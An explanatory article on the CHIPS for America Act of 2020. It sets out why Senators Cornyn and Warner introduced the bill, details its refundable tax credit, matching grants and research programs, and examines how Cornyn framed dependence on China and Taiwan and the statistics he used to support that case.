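# The CHIPS for America Act of 2020, introduced by John Cornyn and Mark Warner

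## Why the bill was introduced in June 2020

The Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act, or CHIPS for America Act, was a bill to bring computer chip manufacturing back to the United States through a tax credit, grants and research programs. Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on 10 June 2020 as S. 3933. Congress never passed it as a separate bill. A revised version became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy, but without the tax credit or any money for the new programs. Congress provided that money in August 2022 through the CHIPS and Science Act.

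### How companies make chips, and where

A semiconductor chip is a piece of silicon, usually smaller than a postage stamp, that can hold billions of tiny switches called transistors. *Semiconductors* (Platzer, Sargent and Sutter, 2020), a background report from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (CRS), divides chipmaking into three stages. Engineers first design the circuits. A factory called a fab then prints the circuits onto a thin silicon disc, or wafer, in more than 250 photographic and chemical steps that can take two months. In the last stage, packaging, a plant slices the wafer into individual chips, encases them in plastic and tests them. Advanced packaging also joins several finished chips so that they work as one component. By an industry estimate, design and fabrication each account for about 45% of a chip's value, and packaging for about 10%.

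Some companies, including Intel and Samsung, do all of this themselves. Starting in the 1980s, others stopped running factories. A fabless company designs chips and pays another company, called a foundry, to manufacture them. The three largest fabless companies by revenue in 2019, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Nvidia, were all American. Apple also uses foundries to make the chips it designs for its phones. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

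Chip design and manufacturing split into separate companies mostly for financial reasons. In 2020, a new fab cost at least $7 billion, and perhaps $20 billion if it was advanced, and much of it could be obsolete in five or six years. To make a profit, an owner has to keep the plant running near full capacity. A foundry can do this by pooling orders from many customers, but a single design company often can't fill a plant by itself. Fabless firms also earn higher and steadier margins than firms with factories. Platzer and colleagues report that by 2018, US-based companies took 62% of the world's fabless revenue but only 10% of foundry revenue, while Taiwanese companies took 73% of foundry revenue.

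Cost is one reason chip manufacturing moved to East Asia as American designers gave up their fabs. One assessment that Platzer and colleagues cite estimated that wafers from a proposed TSMC plant in Arizona would cost at least 7% more to make than wafers from Taiwan or China, because the plant would be small and construction, labor and utilities would cost more. Cornyn later said in a Senate speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *CHIPS for America Act* (2022), that building a fab in the United States cost roughly 30% more than in Asia. The first figure is for the finished wafer and the second is for building the plant, so both can be right. Government support is another reason. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *CHIPS for America Act Would Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing, Innovation* (2020), the association's chair, Keith Jackson, blamed "substantial government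 investments from global competitors" for the low American share of manufacturing. SEMI (2020), a trade group for the wider electronics supply chain, also pointed to foreign incentives and the lack of a federal incentive. The two explanations overlap because subsidies help make plants cheaper in Asia.

Chip manufacturing is usually measured by fabrication capacity, the quantity of wafers that a country's fabs can process. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors, CHIPS for America, and Appropriations* (2022) puts the US share of world capacity at around 40% in 1990, 13.8% in 2015 and 12% in 2020. In 2019 South Korea had 28%, Taiwan 22%, Japan 16% and China 12%, together nearly four-fifths of the world total. Platzer and colleagues give slightly lower US figures, 13% for 2015 and 11% for 2019. They also put China at 8% in 2015, so it had roughly caught up with the United States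 by 2019.

These numbers are shares, and a country's share can shrink even if its factories stay where they are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which had a strong incentive to paint a bleak picture, described the American manufacturing footprint as "stable", with commercial fabs in 18 states, but other countries had built faster. The numbers also don't reflect differences in quality, because a wafer of old-generation memory chips counts the same as a wafer of the newest processors. China's fabs were at least a generation behind the leaders, so its 12% and America's 12% were not equivalent. Only three companies in the world (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) could make chips at the most advanced level, with features of 10 nanometers or smaller, and most of TSMC's production was in Taiwan. A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, and smaller features generally mean a more powerful chip.

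### The spring of 2020

None of this was new in 2020. SEMI had long campaigned for a tax credit, and the American share had been falling for thirty years. The sponsors attributed the timing to the pandemic. In late July 2020, Cornyn and Warner discussed the bill at *Online Event*, a discussion of the chip industry held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Cornyn said that shortages of protective equipment and medicines had shown how exposed American supply chains were, and that COVID-19 had "sort of kind of pushed us over the edge". He called the bill uncomfortable for someone raised to believe in free markets. Representative Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who sponsored the House version, said at another CSIS *Online Event* that autumn that he did not think the policy would have been possible without COVID. Politicians are not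 always reliable about their own motives, but this explanation seems more credible because it was unflattering for two Republicans to admit they had set aside a principle.

Whalen (2020), in *Lawmakers propose billions to boost U.S. semiconductor manufacturing and research*, reported that the bill was also introduced amid worsening tension between the United States and China. Warner, a former telecommunications investor, had once believed that bringing China into the world economy would be better for everyone, but he said Huawei, the Chinese maker of 5G mobile-network equipment, had led him to think that view largely wrong. He said at CSIS that Huawei began with a protected home market worth about 30% of world demand and then received a $100 billion line of credit, and that no American, Korean, Indian or French company could compete with that. In May 2020 the Commerce Department began to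 restrict sales to Huawei, a TSMC customer, of chips that foreign fabs made with American software or equipment.

On 15 May TSMC (2020) announced that it intended to build a fab in Arizona. The company planned to spend about $12 billion from 2021 to 2029, start production in 2024, and process 20,000 wafers a month with its 5-nanometer technology, then the newest generation. The plant would directly employ more than 1,600 people. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, called the plan a "renaissance in American manufacturing", according to the Taipei Times (2020). Four days after the announcement, three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Patrick Leahy and Jack Reed, wrote to the administration to ask about relying on a foreign-owned producer and about the incentives offered to TSMC.

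In its announcement, TSMC said the project depended on a "commitment to support" from the federal government and Arizona, and called American adoption of "forward-looking investment policies" crucial to its success. The administration could negotiate with the company, but only Congress could create a new tax credit or fund new grants. Cornyn and Warner introduced their bill 26 days after the announcement. McCaul later called the Arizona plant a kind of pilot program for the bill, and Cornyn said in his 2022 speech that TSMC was building there expecting federal grants.

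Cornyn and McCaul have both said that the administration asked for the legislation, though their accounts differ in detail. In Route Fifty's *Two Texans in Congress defend CHIPS Act* (March 2025), McCaul says that Ross and Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, approached him in 2020 while he was leading the China Task Force, a group of House Republicans. They wanted help to make "national security assets" at home and move supply chains out of Taiwan. Cornyn gave a similar account to the Senate in June 2026, published by his office as *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom* (2026). He says that Pompeo and Ross were the first in the administration to raise concerns, and that the administration was already worried and had asked Congress to act before the pandemic.

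At CSIS in July 2020, Cornyn described a less direct origin for the bill. He said the State and Commerce Departments were negotiating with TSMC, and he heard about the matter from a contact on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board who was working on it but did not know how to get a law passed. Cornyn said he offered to see what he could do and called Warner. Keith Krach, a State Department official at the time, instead remembers that his team secured the TSMC deal and then contacted both senators.

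Cornyn's and McCaul's later accounts of the bill's origins warrant some caution. By March 2025 President Trump was calling the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" and asking Congress to get rid of it, and Cornyn and McCaul wanted Republicans to see it as their own. In *President Trump must focus on CHIPS act for Texas, U.S. manufacturing success*, Cornyn and McCaul (2025) called the program "a brainchild of his first administration". Still, evidence of the administration's involvement predates that dispute. In July 2020 Cornyn credited both Pompeo and Ross with the TSMC talks, and before the bill existed McCaul said he was pleased the administration was considering options, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Urges Congressional Leadership to Support Cutting Edge Semiconductor Manufacturing*. The evidence that Pompeo or Ross personally asked for a bill comes mainly from Cornyn's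 and McCaul's later recollections.

### The sponsors and the industry

Cornyn admitted in 2022 that he had known little about semiconductors when he started, but he was well placed to pursue a chip bill. He and Warner both sat on the Finance Committee, which handles taxes, and on the Intelligence Committee, where Warner was vice chairman. They had spent more than two years arranging classified briefings on China for investors, companies and universities. Cornyn had also led an earlier law that tightened government review of foreign investment, which he passed as part of the annual defense bill. Warner had led their work on 5G with Cornyn in support, but he called himself Cornyn's "wingman" on chips.

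McCaul introduced the House companion, H.R. 7178, on 11 June with Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, as lead cosponsor. He was the senior Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Samsung had a large plant in his Austin district. He said at CSIS that autumn that one of his first thoughts was to find a Democratic partner, and that California made sense because of Silicon Valley and because both the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, and the Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy, came from there.

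The Senate bill eventually had 11 cosponsors, according to BillTrack50's *CHIPS for America Act* (2020). The six Republicans were Marsha Blackburn, Susan Collins, Martha McSally, Jim Risch, Marco Rubio and Todd Young. The five Democrats were Warner, Chris Coons, Kirsten Gillibrand, Martin Heinrich and Kyrsten Sinema, who later became an independent. Some of the bill's backers had a local interest in it. McSally and Sinema were the two senators from Arizona, Cornyn's state of Texas was among the three leading states for chip employment, and Warner's state of Virginia had a fab belonging to the memory-chip maker Micron.

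The Senate referred the bill to the Finance Committee on the day it was introduced, and ProPublica's *S.3933* (2020) lists no later action. The House version went to six committees, including the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee.

Both trade groups endorsed the bill within two days, and both represented companies that stood to gain from it. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents 95% of the American chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of foreign chip firms. SEMI has more than 2,100 member companies, including makers of fab equipment, which the proposed credit would have covered along with buildings. The industry also helped shape the text. McCaul said that the association had told lawmakers it needed a grant program and, above all, a tax credit payable in cash, because fabs cost so much before they earn anything. "And so we kind of put their ideas in a bill," he said.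 His account is compatible with the story of a request from the administration, despite some tension between the two, because officials wanted more chip factories in the country and the industry told lawmakers what it needed to build them.

### Authorization and appropriation

Much of the bill's later history depends on the difference between an authorization and an appropriation. An authorization is a law that creates a program or lets an agency run one. Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* that an authorization does not supply an appropriation, which is the law that lets the agency commit money and pay it out.

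Suppose Congress passes a law that allows the Commerce Department to give up to $1 billion to companies that build fabs. The department can then draft rules and decide what a good application looks like, but it cannot promise companies any of the money until a second law appropriates it. If the second law appropriates $600 million, the department can award $600 million.

Once a tax credit is in the tax code, qualifying companies can claim it on their returns without Congress voting each year to fund it. Authorizations, appropriations and tax credits also go through different committees, so a bill that combined grants with a tax credit needed the consent of the lawmakers responsible for policy, tax law and spending. In the autumn of 2020 McCaul was hopeful that funding would come once the authorization was in place, saying "the appropriation should follow." Congress appropriated the money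 in August 2022, 19 months after the authorization became law.

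## What the bill would have paid for, and how

The CHIPS for America Act offered chipmakers a tax credit and offered states matching grants. It also authorized research programs, a fund to share with allied countries, a defense research priority and a survey of the chip industry. Only the tax credit could have paid out without a later appropriation. LegiScan's database entry *US SB3933* (2020) lists the Senate and House bills as the same, so this section cites the House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act* (2020), for both.

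### The tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a company subtract part of what it spends on buildings and machines from the tax it owes. The bill set the share at 40% through the end of 2024, 30% in 2025, 20% in 2026 and zero after that. The rate depended on the year the company put a machine into service or incurred the cost of building work, so a single fab could qualify for several rates.

The Treasury, in consultation with the Commerce Department, would have decided which equipment qualified. A machine had to be for making or processing semiconductors, or for research on them, and the company had to put it into service in the United States. Lease costs for such machines counted too. A company could also claim the cost of constructing a new fab or of buying or upgrading an existing building, along with piping, lighting, movable partitions and the systems that keep a fab's air clean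 and its temperature and humidity steady. It could not claim the land, because the credit covered only depreciable property, which under tax law excludes land.

The credit had no technology test, so a plant making older chips for cars would have earned the same rate as one making the newest processors. Foreign companies could have claimed it for their American plants, so TSMC and Samsung stood to benefit alongside Intel. A company could also have expanded in China without losing the credit. In 2022, Congress created a 25% credit under the same section number of the tax code. According to The Tax Adviser, that credit excluded companies that materially expanded their chipmaking in China.

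Suppose a company spent $3 billion on a fab building in 2024 and put $7 billion of equipment into service there in 2025. Equipment is the larger item because expensive tools account for much of a fab's cost, as a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post noted when the bill came out. Under the 2020 version, the company would have received a 40% credit on the building, or $1.2 billion, and a 30% credit on the equipment, or $2.1 billion. The total would have been $3.3 billion, or 33% of what it spent.

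The credit was also refundable. If the company in the example owed only $500 million in federal income tax for 2025, the $2.1 billion equipment credit would eliminate that tax and the Treasury would pay the company the remaining $1.6 billion in cash. With an ordinary business credit, the company would have to wait until it owed enough tax to use the rest, which could take a long time for a new fab.

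In return, the company would give up some later tax deductions. A business normally deducts the cost of buildings and equipment over several years. The total it can deduct is called the basis, which is usually what it paid. The bill reduced the basis by the amount of the credit, so the company could deduct $6.7 billion over time instead of $10 billion. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, losing $3.3 billion in deductions would cost it about $690 million. The company would still be about $2.6 billion better off, and somewhat more in practice, because it would receive the credit years before it lost most of the deductions. It could not claim any other federal tax credit on the same spending.

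The falling rates put pressure on companies to build quickly. If the $7 billion of equipment went into service in 2026 instead of 2025, the company would lose $700 million of its credit, and if it slipped into 2027, the company would lose the whole $2.1 billion. TSMC planned to spend money in Arizona until 2029, and its last three years of spending would have earned no credit under this schedule. But the bill borrowed an older tax rule that let companies claim credits on some long projects as they paid for them, which might have eased the deadline for equipment that took years to build. Another clause kept the credit from increasing what multinational companies owed under a separate minimum tax.

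The tax cut needed no further vote in Congress, but the cash payments might have. The Treasury pays tax refunds from a permanent appropriation, in section 1324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code. When a credit is worth more than the taxpayer owes, the Treasury can use that appropriation to pay the excess only if Congress created the credit before 1978 or in a 1997 tax law, or has added it to a list in the section. Congress has often added credits to the list, including in 2009, 2010 and March 2020, but Cornyn and Warner's bill did not add theirs. On a strict reading, the company in the example could have erased its $500 million tax bill but might not have received the other $1.6 billion. This looks like a drafting oversight, because the sponsors clearly intended the Treasury to pay the excess and a one-line amendment would have allowed it.

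### Grants to match state incentives

States and cities already competed for factories with tax breaks, cheap land and money for training workers. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to match those offers. A state or local government would first reach a deal with a chip company, then apply to the department and describe what it had offered. The department would have to approve the application if the company had agreed to build and the Secretary of Commerce found that the plant was in the interest of the United States.

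The department would then pay the state or local government, not the company. In the version that became law, published in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), the company applies for the grant itself.

The bill required the federal grant to be worth at least as much as the local incentive and set no upper limit, though the sponsors called this a match. It did not require the state to pass the money on. If a state offered a company $500 million in property tax relief and received a $500 million federal grant, it could give the grant to the company, doubling the package to $1 billion, or keep it to cover the cost of its own offer. Either way, the state would have less reason to bargain hard, since every extra dollar it promised could bring in at least one more federal dollar. The Secretary could refuse a plant that was not in the national interest, but the bill gave no rule for choosing between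 good applications if the money ran short.

The grants would have covered a wider range of plants than the sponsors' publicity suggested. Senator Cornyn told the press that the grants were for fabs "with advanced manufacturing capabilities", and Senator Warner (2020) used the same phrase about a foundry. The bill's text allowed grants for any "fabrication (or other essential) facility" related to making semiconductors. That could include a plant for older chips, and probably a packaging plant.

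The department would have had to take back the full grant if a company did not complete its plant within five years of the grant. The bill did not define completion, which could have caused trouble for a project like TSMC's, where production would start years before the spending ended. The department would also have had to take back the full grant if, during its term, the company chose to do joint research or technology licensing with the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in an area that the Secretary considered sensitive.

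This second condition covered dealings with governments, so a research deal with a private Chinese company would not clearly have broken it, and neither would building another fab in China. If a company did break it, the department would have recovered the money from the state or local government, even though the company was at fault. A state would have needed its own contract with the company to get that money back.

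The grants would have come from a trust fund financed by tariffs. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US government to charge duties in response to unfair foreign trade practices, and the Trump administration had used it since 2018 to tax a large share of Chinese imports. From fiscal year 2021, the Treasury would have moved an amount equal to these receipts into the fund, up to $10 billion a year. The fund could not have held more than $10 billion at a time, but the Treasury could have refilled it as Commerce spent from it. The total over several years could therefore have been larger than the "$10 billion federal match program" described in the senators' press summaries.

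The program would still have cost the government money, despite the obvious political appeal of paying for American fabs with tariffs on Chinese goods. The Treasury was already collecting the duties and using them for other things, so the government would have had to borrow, tax or cut elsewhere to replace whatever it moved into the fund. The fund would also have shrunk if the United States and China had settled their trade dispute and lifted the tariffs. Transfers into the fund would have been automatic, but Commerce could have spent the money only "as provided in advance in an appropriations Act", so the tariff receipts could have reached the $10 billion limit without any state receiving a grant.

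### Research programs

The bill would have authorized $15 billion for five research efforts, plus $250 million for a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress would still have had to appropriate all of the money.

| Program | Amount authorized | Available through fiscal year | Purpose |
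|---|---|---|---|
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | $3 billion | 2030 | Research on advanced chips and production of prototypes, with companies and federal agencies |
| Electronics Resurgence Initiative, Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | $2 billion | 2025 | New materials, designs and ways of combining chips |
| National Science Foundation | $3 billion | 2025 | Basic semiconductor research |
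| Department of Energy | $2 billion | 2025 | Basic semiconductor research |
| Advanced Packaging National Manufacturing Institute | $5 billion | 2025 | Packaging research, technical standards, investment in new suppliers and worker training |
| **Subtotal** | **$15 billion** | | |
| NIST program | $50 million a year, $250 million in all | 2025 | Measurement methods, supply chain checks and a manufacturing institute |

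The technology center was the least developed of these ideas. It appears only in the bill's list of authorized sums, in one sentence that describes its participants and its work. The sponsors did not settle who would run the center, where it would be or how companies would join. Its prototyping work could still have filled a gap, because commercial fabs have little spare capacity for experiments.

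DARPA, which funds high-risk research for the military, started the Electronics Resurgence Initiative in 2017 as a five-year, $1.5 billion program. Platzer and colleagues explain that it was meant to overcome obstacles to Moore's law, the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2018 it had moved on to stacking different kinds of chips together, new materials, specialized circuits and secure design. The bill would have supported the program at an average of $400 million a year, not dramatically more than the $318 million the Defense Department had already requested for it for fiscal year 2021 (Peterson, 2020, *Lawmakers Propose Multibillion Dollar Semiconductor R&D Push*).

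The civilian science agencies would have received a much larger increase. The National Science Foundation, which mostly funds university research, had requested $84 million for semiconductor and microelectronics research in 2021. The bill's $3 billion, spread evenly over five years, would have come to $600 million a year, about seven times as much. The Energy Department's Office of Science wanted to raise funding for its microelectronics initiative from $5 million to $45 million. The bill would have provided the department an average of $400 million a year, nearly nine times the $45 million.

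The largest sum, $5 billion, was for packaging, although packaging adds far less to a chip's value than design or fabrication. The bill assigned specific uses to just $1 billion of that, with half for research programs and half for an investment fund to help start a domestic packaging industry. The rest could go toward setting standards, forming partnerships with companies and creating apprenticeships with the Labor Department. The bill allowed the Commerce Department to create the institute but did not require it to.

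NIST's program was small by comparison. It would have received $10 million a year for measuring and testing chips made with 3-nanometer or more advanced processes, and $10 million a year for methods of checking that chips were secure and their supply chains sound. Another $30 million a year would have paid for a semiconductor institute in Manufacturing USA, a network of centers where government, industry and universities develop production methods together. That $150 million over five years was about twice the federal share of PowerAmerica, the network's existing power electronics institute. The new institute could have studied automated maintenance of chipmaking machines, trained workers and developed packaging methods, so it might have overlapped with the much larger packaging institute.

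To keep these programs from conflicting, the president was to set up a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal science policy. The subcommittee would write a national strategy for semiconductor research, update it at least every five years, and advise on funding.

### Allies, defense and the industry survey

The bill would also have authorized $750 million for a Multilateral Microelectronics Security Fund, which the State Department would have used together with money from allied governments to support secure chips and supply chains. Congress would still have had to appropriate the $750 million, and the Secretary of State could not have spent any of it before reaching an agreement with partner governments. Anything left after ten years would have gone back to the Treasury.

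The agreement also had to commit partners to disclosing their subsidies to chip companies and to taking a common approach to countries outside the agreement that hid theirs. Partners would also align their rules more closely on chip exports to countries that any of them saw as a security risk, and coordinate their policies toward "nonmarket economies", a trade-law term for countries where the state heavily influences prices and production. The bill did not name China here, but China was the obvious target. These were ambitious terms for $750 million, less than a tenth of the cost of the fab in the earlier example. Allies with chip industries would have had to open their subsidy programs to scrutiny just as the United States was preparing a large program of its own. The bill did not name the partners or set their contributions.

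The bill made semiconductors a priority in the Defense Department's research and worker training, and required the department to set aside at least $50 million a year for them from its existing research budget. The department was already far above that minimum. Peterson reports that its 2021 request included $597 million for a program to obtain trustworthy chips for the military, on top of the $318 million for DARPA's initiative, which together came to about 18 times the minimum. Mark Lewis, a senior Pentagon research official, had also recently called microelectronics the department's "No. 1 priority". The requirement would have changed little in 2021, though it might have protected chip research from a future administration with other interests.

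The bill would also have given the president 120 days to send Congress a plan for expanding domestic chip production under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government finance production it considers essential to defense. He would have had to start carrying out the plan at once, "if funding is available for that purpose".

The industry survey was potentially more intrusive. The Commerce Department was to use its powers under the same 1950 law to make companies answer, including foreign companies with substantial business in the United States. Companies would have had to report their costs, equipment, suppliers, sales and finances, and every subsidy they received in each country where they operated. They would also have had to disclose requests for information from China and any sales, licenses or partnerships involving the Chinese military. Governments seldom publish full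 details of their support for chipmakers, so the answers could have helped officials judge much better how large American subsidies needed to be.

The bill required Commerce to start the survey within 90 days, but it set no date for finishing it and did not require a report. Cornyn and Warner, however, told the press that Commerce would have to complete a report within 90 days.

### The size of the bill

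The two senators also left the $3 billion technology center out of their press summaries. The research items they listed total $12 billion, and news coverage used that figure. Reuters valued the bill at more than $22.8 billion, roughly the sum of $10 billion in grants, $12 billion for research and the $750 million allied fund, without the tax credit. BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported $25 billion, a congressional aide's estimate that covered five years and included state money.

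The amounts in the bill's text total $26 billion, including the center and the NIST program and counting the grant fund once at its $10 billion limit. The tax credit was not included in that total and had no overall limit. Three fabs like the one in the example would have earned $9.9 billion in credits, almost as much as the grant fund's limit, and every additional plant that companies built before 2027 would have increased the cost.

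Chip companies knew that Congress still had to appropriate the $26 billion. In late July 2020, six weeks after the bill was introduced, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) asked Congress to fund the bill's programs in the next pandemic recovery package. The association listed the refundable tax credit first among its requests.

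## Cornyn's argument about dependence on China and Taiwan

Cornyn made his fullest early case for the bill in the Senate on 21 July 2020, during debate on that year's NDAA, and he repeated it with changes for the next six years. He argued that the economy and the military cannot work without chips, that the United States makes a shrinking share of them, and that high costs and foreign subsidies keep companies from bringing production back. He concluded that, because something could cut off the supply from Asia, the federal government should pay companies to build fabs at home. Hardly anyone in Congress disputed that chips matter, but it was harder to settle what might cut off the supply and whether subsidies were the right protection.

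### The case for federal money

In the July speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), Cornyn listed phones, cell towers, farming and missile defenses among the things that rely on chips. He later asked his staff how many chips were in one interceptor for Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defense system, and told the Senate in his February 2022 speech that the answer was 750. The count doesn't show where those chips came from or how advanced they were.

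The military need is also easier to meet than the economic one. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) estimated that a $50 billion federal program could create enough capacity to meet American demand for the advanced processors used in defense, aerospace and critical infrastructure. The country would presumably still import most of the chips in its phones and laptops.

Cornyn said the American share of world chip production had dropped from about a quarter in 2000 to 12%, although American companies still had 47% of sales. In the Senate the same day, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, blamed the decline on the constant, enormous investment that chipmaking requires and on the foreign governments that subsidize it. He said cheap labor abroad was not the main reason, because chip factories need few workers. On subsidies, Cornyn cited an estimate by the OECD, an organization of mostly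 wealthy countries, that 21 large chip companies received more than $50 billion in government support between 2014 and 2018.

He also relied heavily on a 30% cost gap, which he described inconsistently. In February 2022 he said a fab cost 30% more to build in the United States, and in a speech that July he said advanced chips cost 30% less to make in Taiwan. These claims differ, since a 30% higher American cost would make Taiwan only 23% cheaper. The consulting firm BCG estimated that owning and running a new fab for ten years costs about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Turning the Tide for Semiconductor Manufacturing in the U.S* (2020) defines the gap the same way.

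BCG attributed between 40% and 70% of the cost gap directly to government incentives. The case for a temporary program is much stronger at the high end of that range, because American subsidies would mostly cancel out foreign ones. At 40%, more than half of the gap comes from other costs, which a company would face again when planning its next fab a few years later.

### From China's rise to an attack on Taiwan

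Cornyn spoke mainly about China on 21 July 2020. He described Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in high-tech manufacturing, and said American hospitals had run short of masks and gowns because the world depended on China for them. He suggested to senators that China had gained while America's share of chipmaking fell. He mentioned Taiwan once, in a list of places that subsidize chip factories.

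Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, said the same day that China's army regularly trains to invade Taiwan and that its missiles could reach all of the main East Asian chipmaking countries. Reed warned that China or North Korea could disrupt or destroy the plants in Taiwan and South Korea that make the most advanced chips. He said that in a confrontation, China could threaten the Western economy by cutting off the supply of chips.

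But at CSIS two days later, Cornyn said he had become more concerned when he learned that there was "a sole source in Taiwan" for some of the most sophisticated chips. He asked the audience to imagine what would happen to Apple, and to American weapons, if the United States could not import them "for some reason". He did not specify the reason, and he did not describe a Chinese attack on Taiwan in either appearance.

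His other remarks from 2020 fit this pattern. In Senator Warner's press release for the bill, Cornyn spoke of relying less on "other countries" without naming any. Law360 reported that some supporters feared future pandemics or trade disputes, and Breaking Defense described the central fear as dependence on manufacturers in China. That December, in *National Defense Authorization Act* (2020), Cornyn defended the whole defense act and spoke at length about the threat from China, but he did not mention chips or Taiwan.

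The emphasis changed gradually in 2021. In May, in *Domestic Manufacturing* (2021), Cornyn said he and Warner had introduced the bill partly because of dependence on Taiwan. Ten days later, in *S. 1260* (2021), he included military conflict among the risks to supply. But in October, in a short video message for *A Time To Choose* (2021), an event held by the American energy-security group SAFE, he mentioned only China, although Taiwan's economy minister also spoke. In November, after leading a congressional trip to Asia, he said in *National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) that losing Taiwan's chips would be "a body blow" to the American economy and national security.

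By February 2022, Cornyn's case centered on a possible attack on Taiwan. He recalled that President Carter had warned in 1980 against any attempt to block the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow route for oil tankers leaving the Persian Gulf. He said China could similarly seize Taiwan's chips and factories and "hold the rest of the world at risk". In a speech that May, he also drew a comparison to Russia, which had just cut off natural gas to Poland and Bulgaria. He said that relying on one country for a critical product lets that country's leader stop the supply at a moment's notice.

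The comparison with oil probably understates how long a disruption would last. Shipping can resume once a strait reopens, but replacing lost fabs would take years, and customers cannot quickly move a chip designed for one company's process to another's. Seizing the fabs would be less useful to China than seizing an oil field. At the SAFE event, Wang Mei-hua, Taiwan's economy minister, said Taiwanese chipmakers buy equipment and key materials from the United States, which could stop selling them. She also said TSMC's chips for Apple go to China for assembly into phones, so Chinese factories would suffer too. That gives China a reason to hold back, though perhaps not a decisive one if it had already chosen war.

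Cornyn was less careful about timing. He has often said that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wants his military to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, which does not set a date for an invasion. China's stated policy is to seek peaceful unification without ruling out force. But in February 2022, Cornyn told the Senate that Xi had "explicitly said" an invasion would happen.

### What his percentages measure

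Cornyn's most frequent statistic about Taiwan was 63%, but he used it to describe different things. On 10 May 2021 he said that Taiwanese companies controlled 63% of "the global market". On 20 May he said that Taiwan accounted for 63% of the world's advanced chips. In a speech on 8 June he used the figure for both Taiwan's share of the chips made in Asia and, a few sentences apart, its share of the advanced market. Asia makes nearly 90% of the world's chips, so 63% of Asia's output would be about 57% of the world total. In February 2022 he said that 63% of all the world's chips came from Taiwan.

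| What is measured | Taiwan's share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to make chips of all kinds | 22% | 2019 | Congressional Research Service |
| Revenue of the whole chip industry | 26% | 2021 | TrendForce |
| Foundry capacity | 48% | 2022 (forecast) | TrendForce |
| Foundry market | 64% | 2021 | TrendForce |
| Capacity to make chips below 10 nanometers | 92% | Published 2021 | Semiconductor Industry Association |

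Cornyn's number most closely matches the foundry market figure in *Localization of Chip Manufacturing Rising* (2022), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. He also introduced the number in May 2021 just after describing TSMC's foundry revenue, so it very likely came from foundry market data. The foundry market leaves out chips that companies such as Intel and Micron make for themselves, so his claim about all the world's chips was far too high. The mistake is common. Route Fifty, for example, reported in 2025 that Taiwan produced over 60% of the world's semiconductors.

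Cornyn understated Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips. In *USICA* (2022), a speech he gave that April, he said 63% came from Taiwan and 92% from Asia. The Semiconductor Industry Association put Taiwan's share alone at 92% and South Korea's at 8%, which supports his conclusion about Taiwan better than his own figures did. He was right that the United States made none of these chips, if "most advanced" means below 10 nanometers, which excludes Intel's 10-nanometer process.

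Cornyn overstated China's position in chipmaking. In July 2020 he said, without naming a source, that China had gone from making no chips in 2000 to making 16% of the world's supply. The Congressional Research Service's figure for 2019 is 12%, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *U.S. Needs Greater Semiconductor Manufacturing Incentives* (2020) gave the same figure that month. Cornyn also said that China planned to invest $1.4 trillion in semiconductor technologies. In his speech of 20 May 2021, he said the $1.4 trillion covered everything from 5G to artificial intelligence and gave $150 billion for chip manufacturing, about a ninth of his earlier figure.

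Cornyn also warned that Asia would have 83% of the world's chipmaking capacity by 2030 if the United States did nothing. Asia already had nearly four-fifths in 2019, so the forecast implied a rise of about five percentage points. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, none of them a US adversary, accounted for most of Asia's share.

In July 2026, Cornyn still gave the American share as "only 12% today", the figure for 2020, in *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China* (Cornyn, 2026). He praised the new fabs that the law had helped pay for, but an unchanged share would suggest that they had only kept pace with growth elsewhere. He blamed the fall from nearly 40% on the Chinese government's aggressive approach. But the share had fallen by about 28 points since 1990, more than twice China's entire share in 2019, so most of the lost share must have gone to other countries.

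### A hostile supplier and a threatened one

China and Taiwan pose different problems, though Cornyn often spoke of them together as parts of one vulnerable supply chain. China is a rival that might withhold chips or use subsidies to drive other producers out of business. In 2020 this was mostly a future risk, because Chinese fabs were behind the leaders and the United States did not need them for its most advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association projected that China's share of manufacturing would reach 28% by 2030. The United States could respond by protecting its capacity to make ordinary chips, including the older types found in cars and appliances.

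Taiwan is a friendly supplier with good reason to keep selling, and Wang said that American customers took 80% of TSMC's advanced production. But a war, a blockade or an earthquake could stop production or shipping. Building advanced fabs elsewhere would reduce this risk, and a TSMC plant in Arizona would do so as well as an American company's. A plant in Europe would also help, though Cornyn wanted the factories in the United States.

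The shortage of masks in 2020 is a reasonable comparison for dependence on China, which made most of them and kept many for itself, but it is of little use for understanding dependence on Taiwan. Cornyn later separated the two problems. In March 2023, according to the Congressional Record (2023), he said that Americans depended on China to produce rare earth elements and drug ingredients, and that China could block the supply of chips by invading Taiwan.

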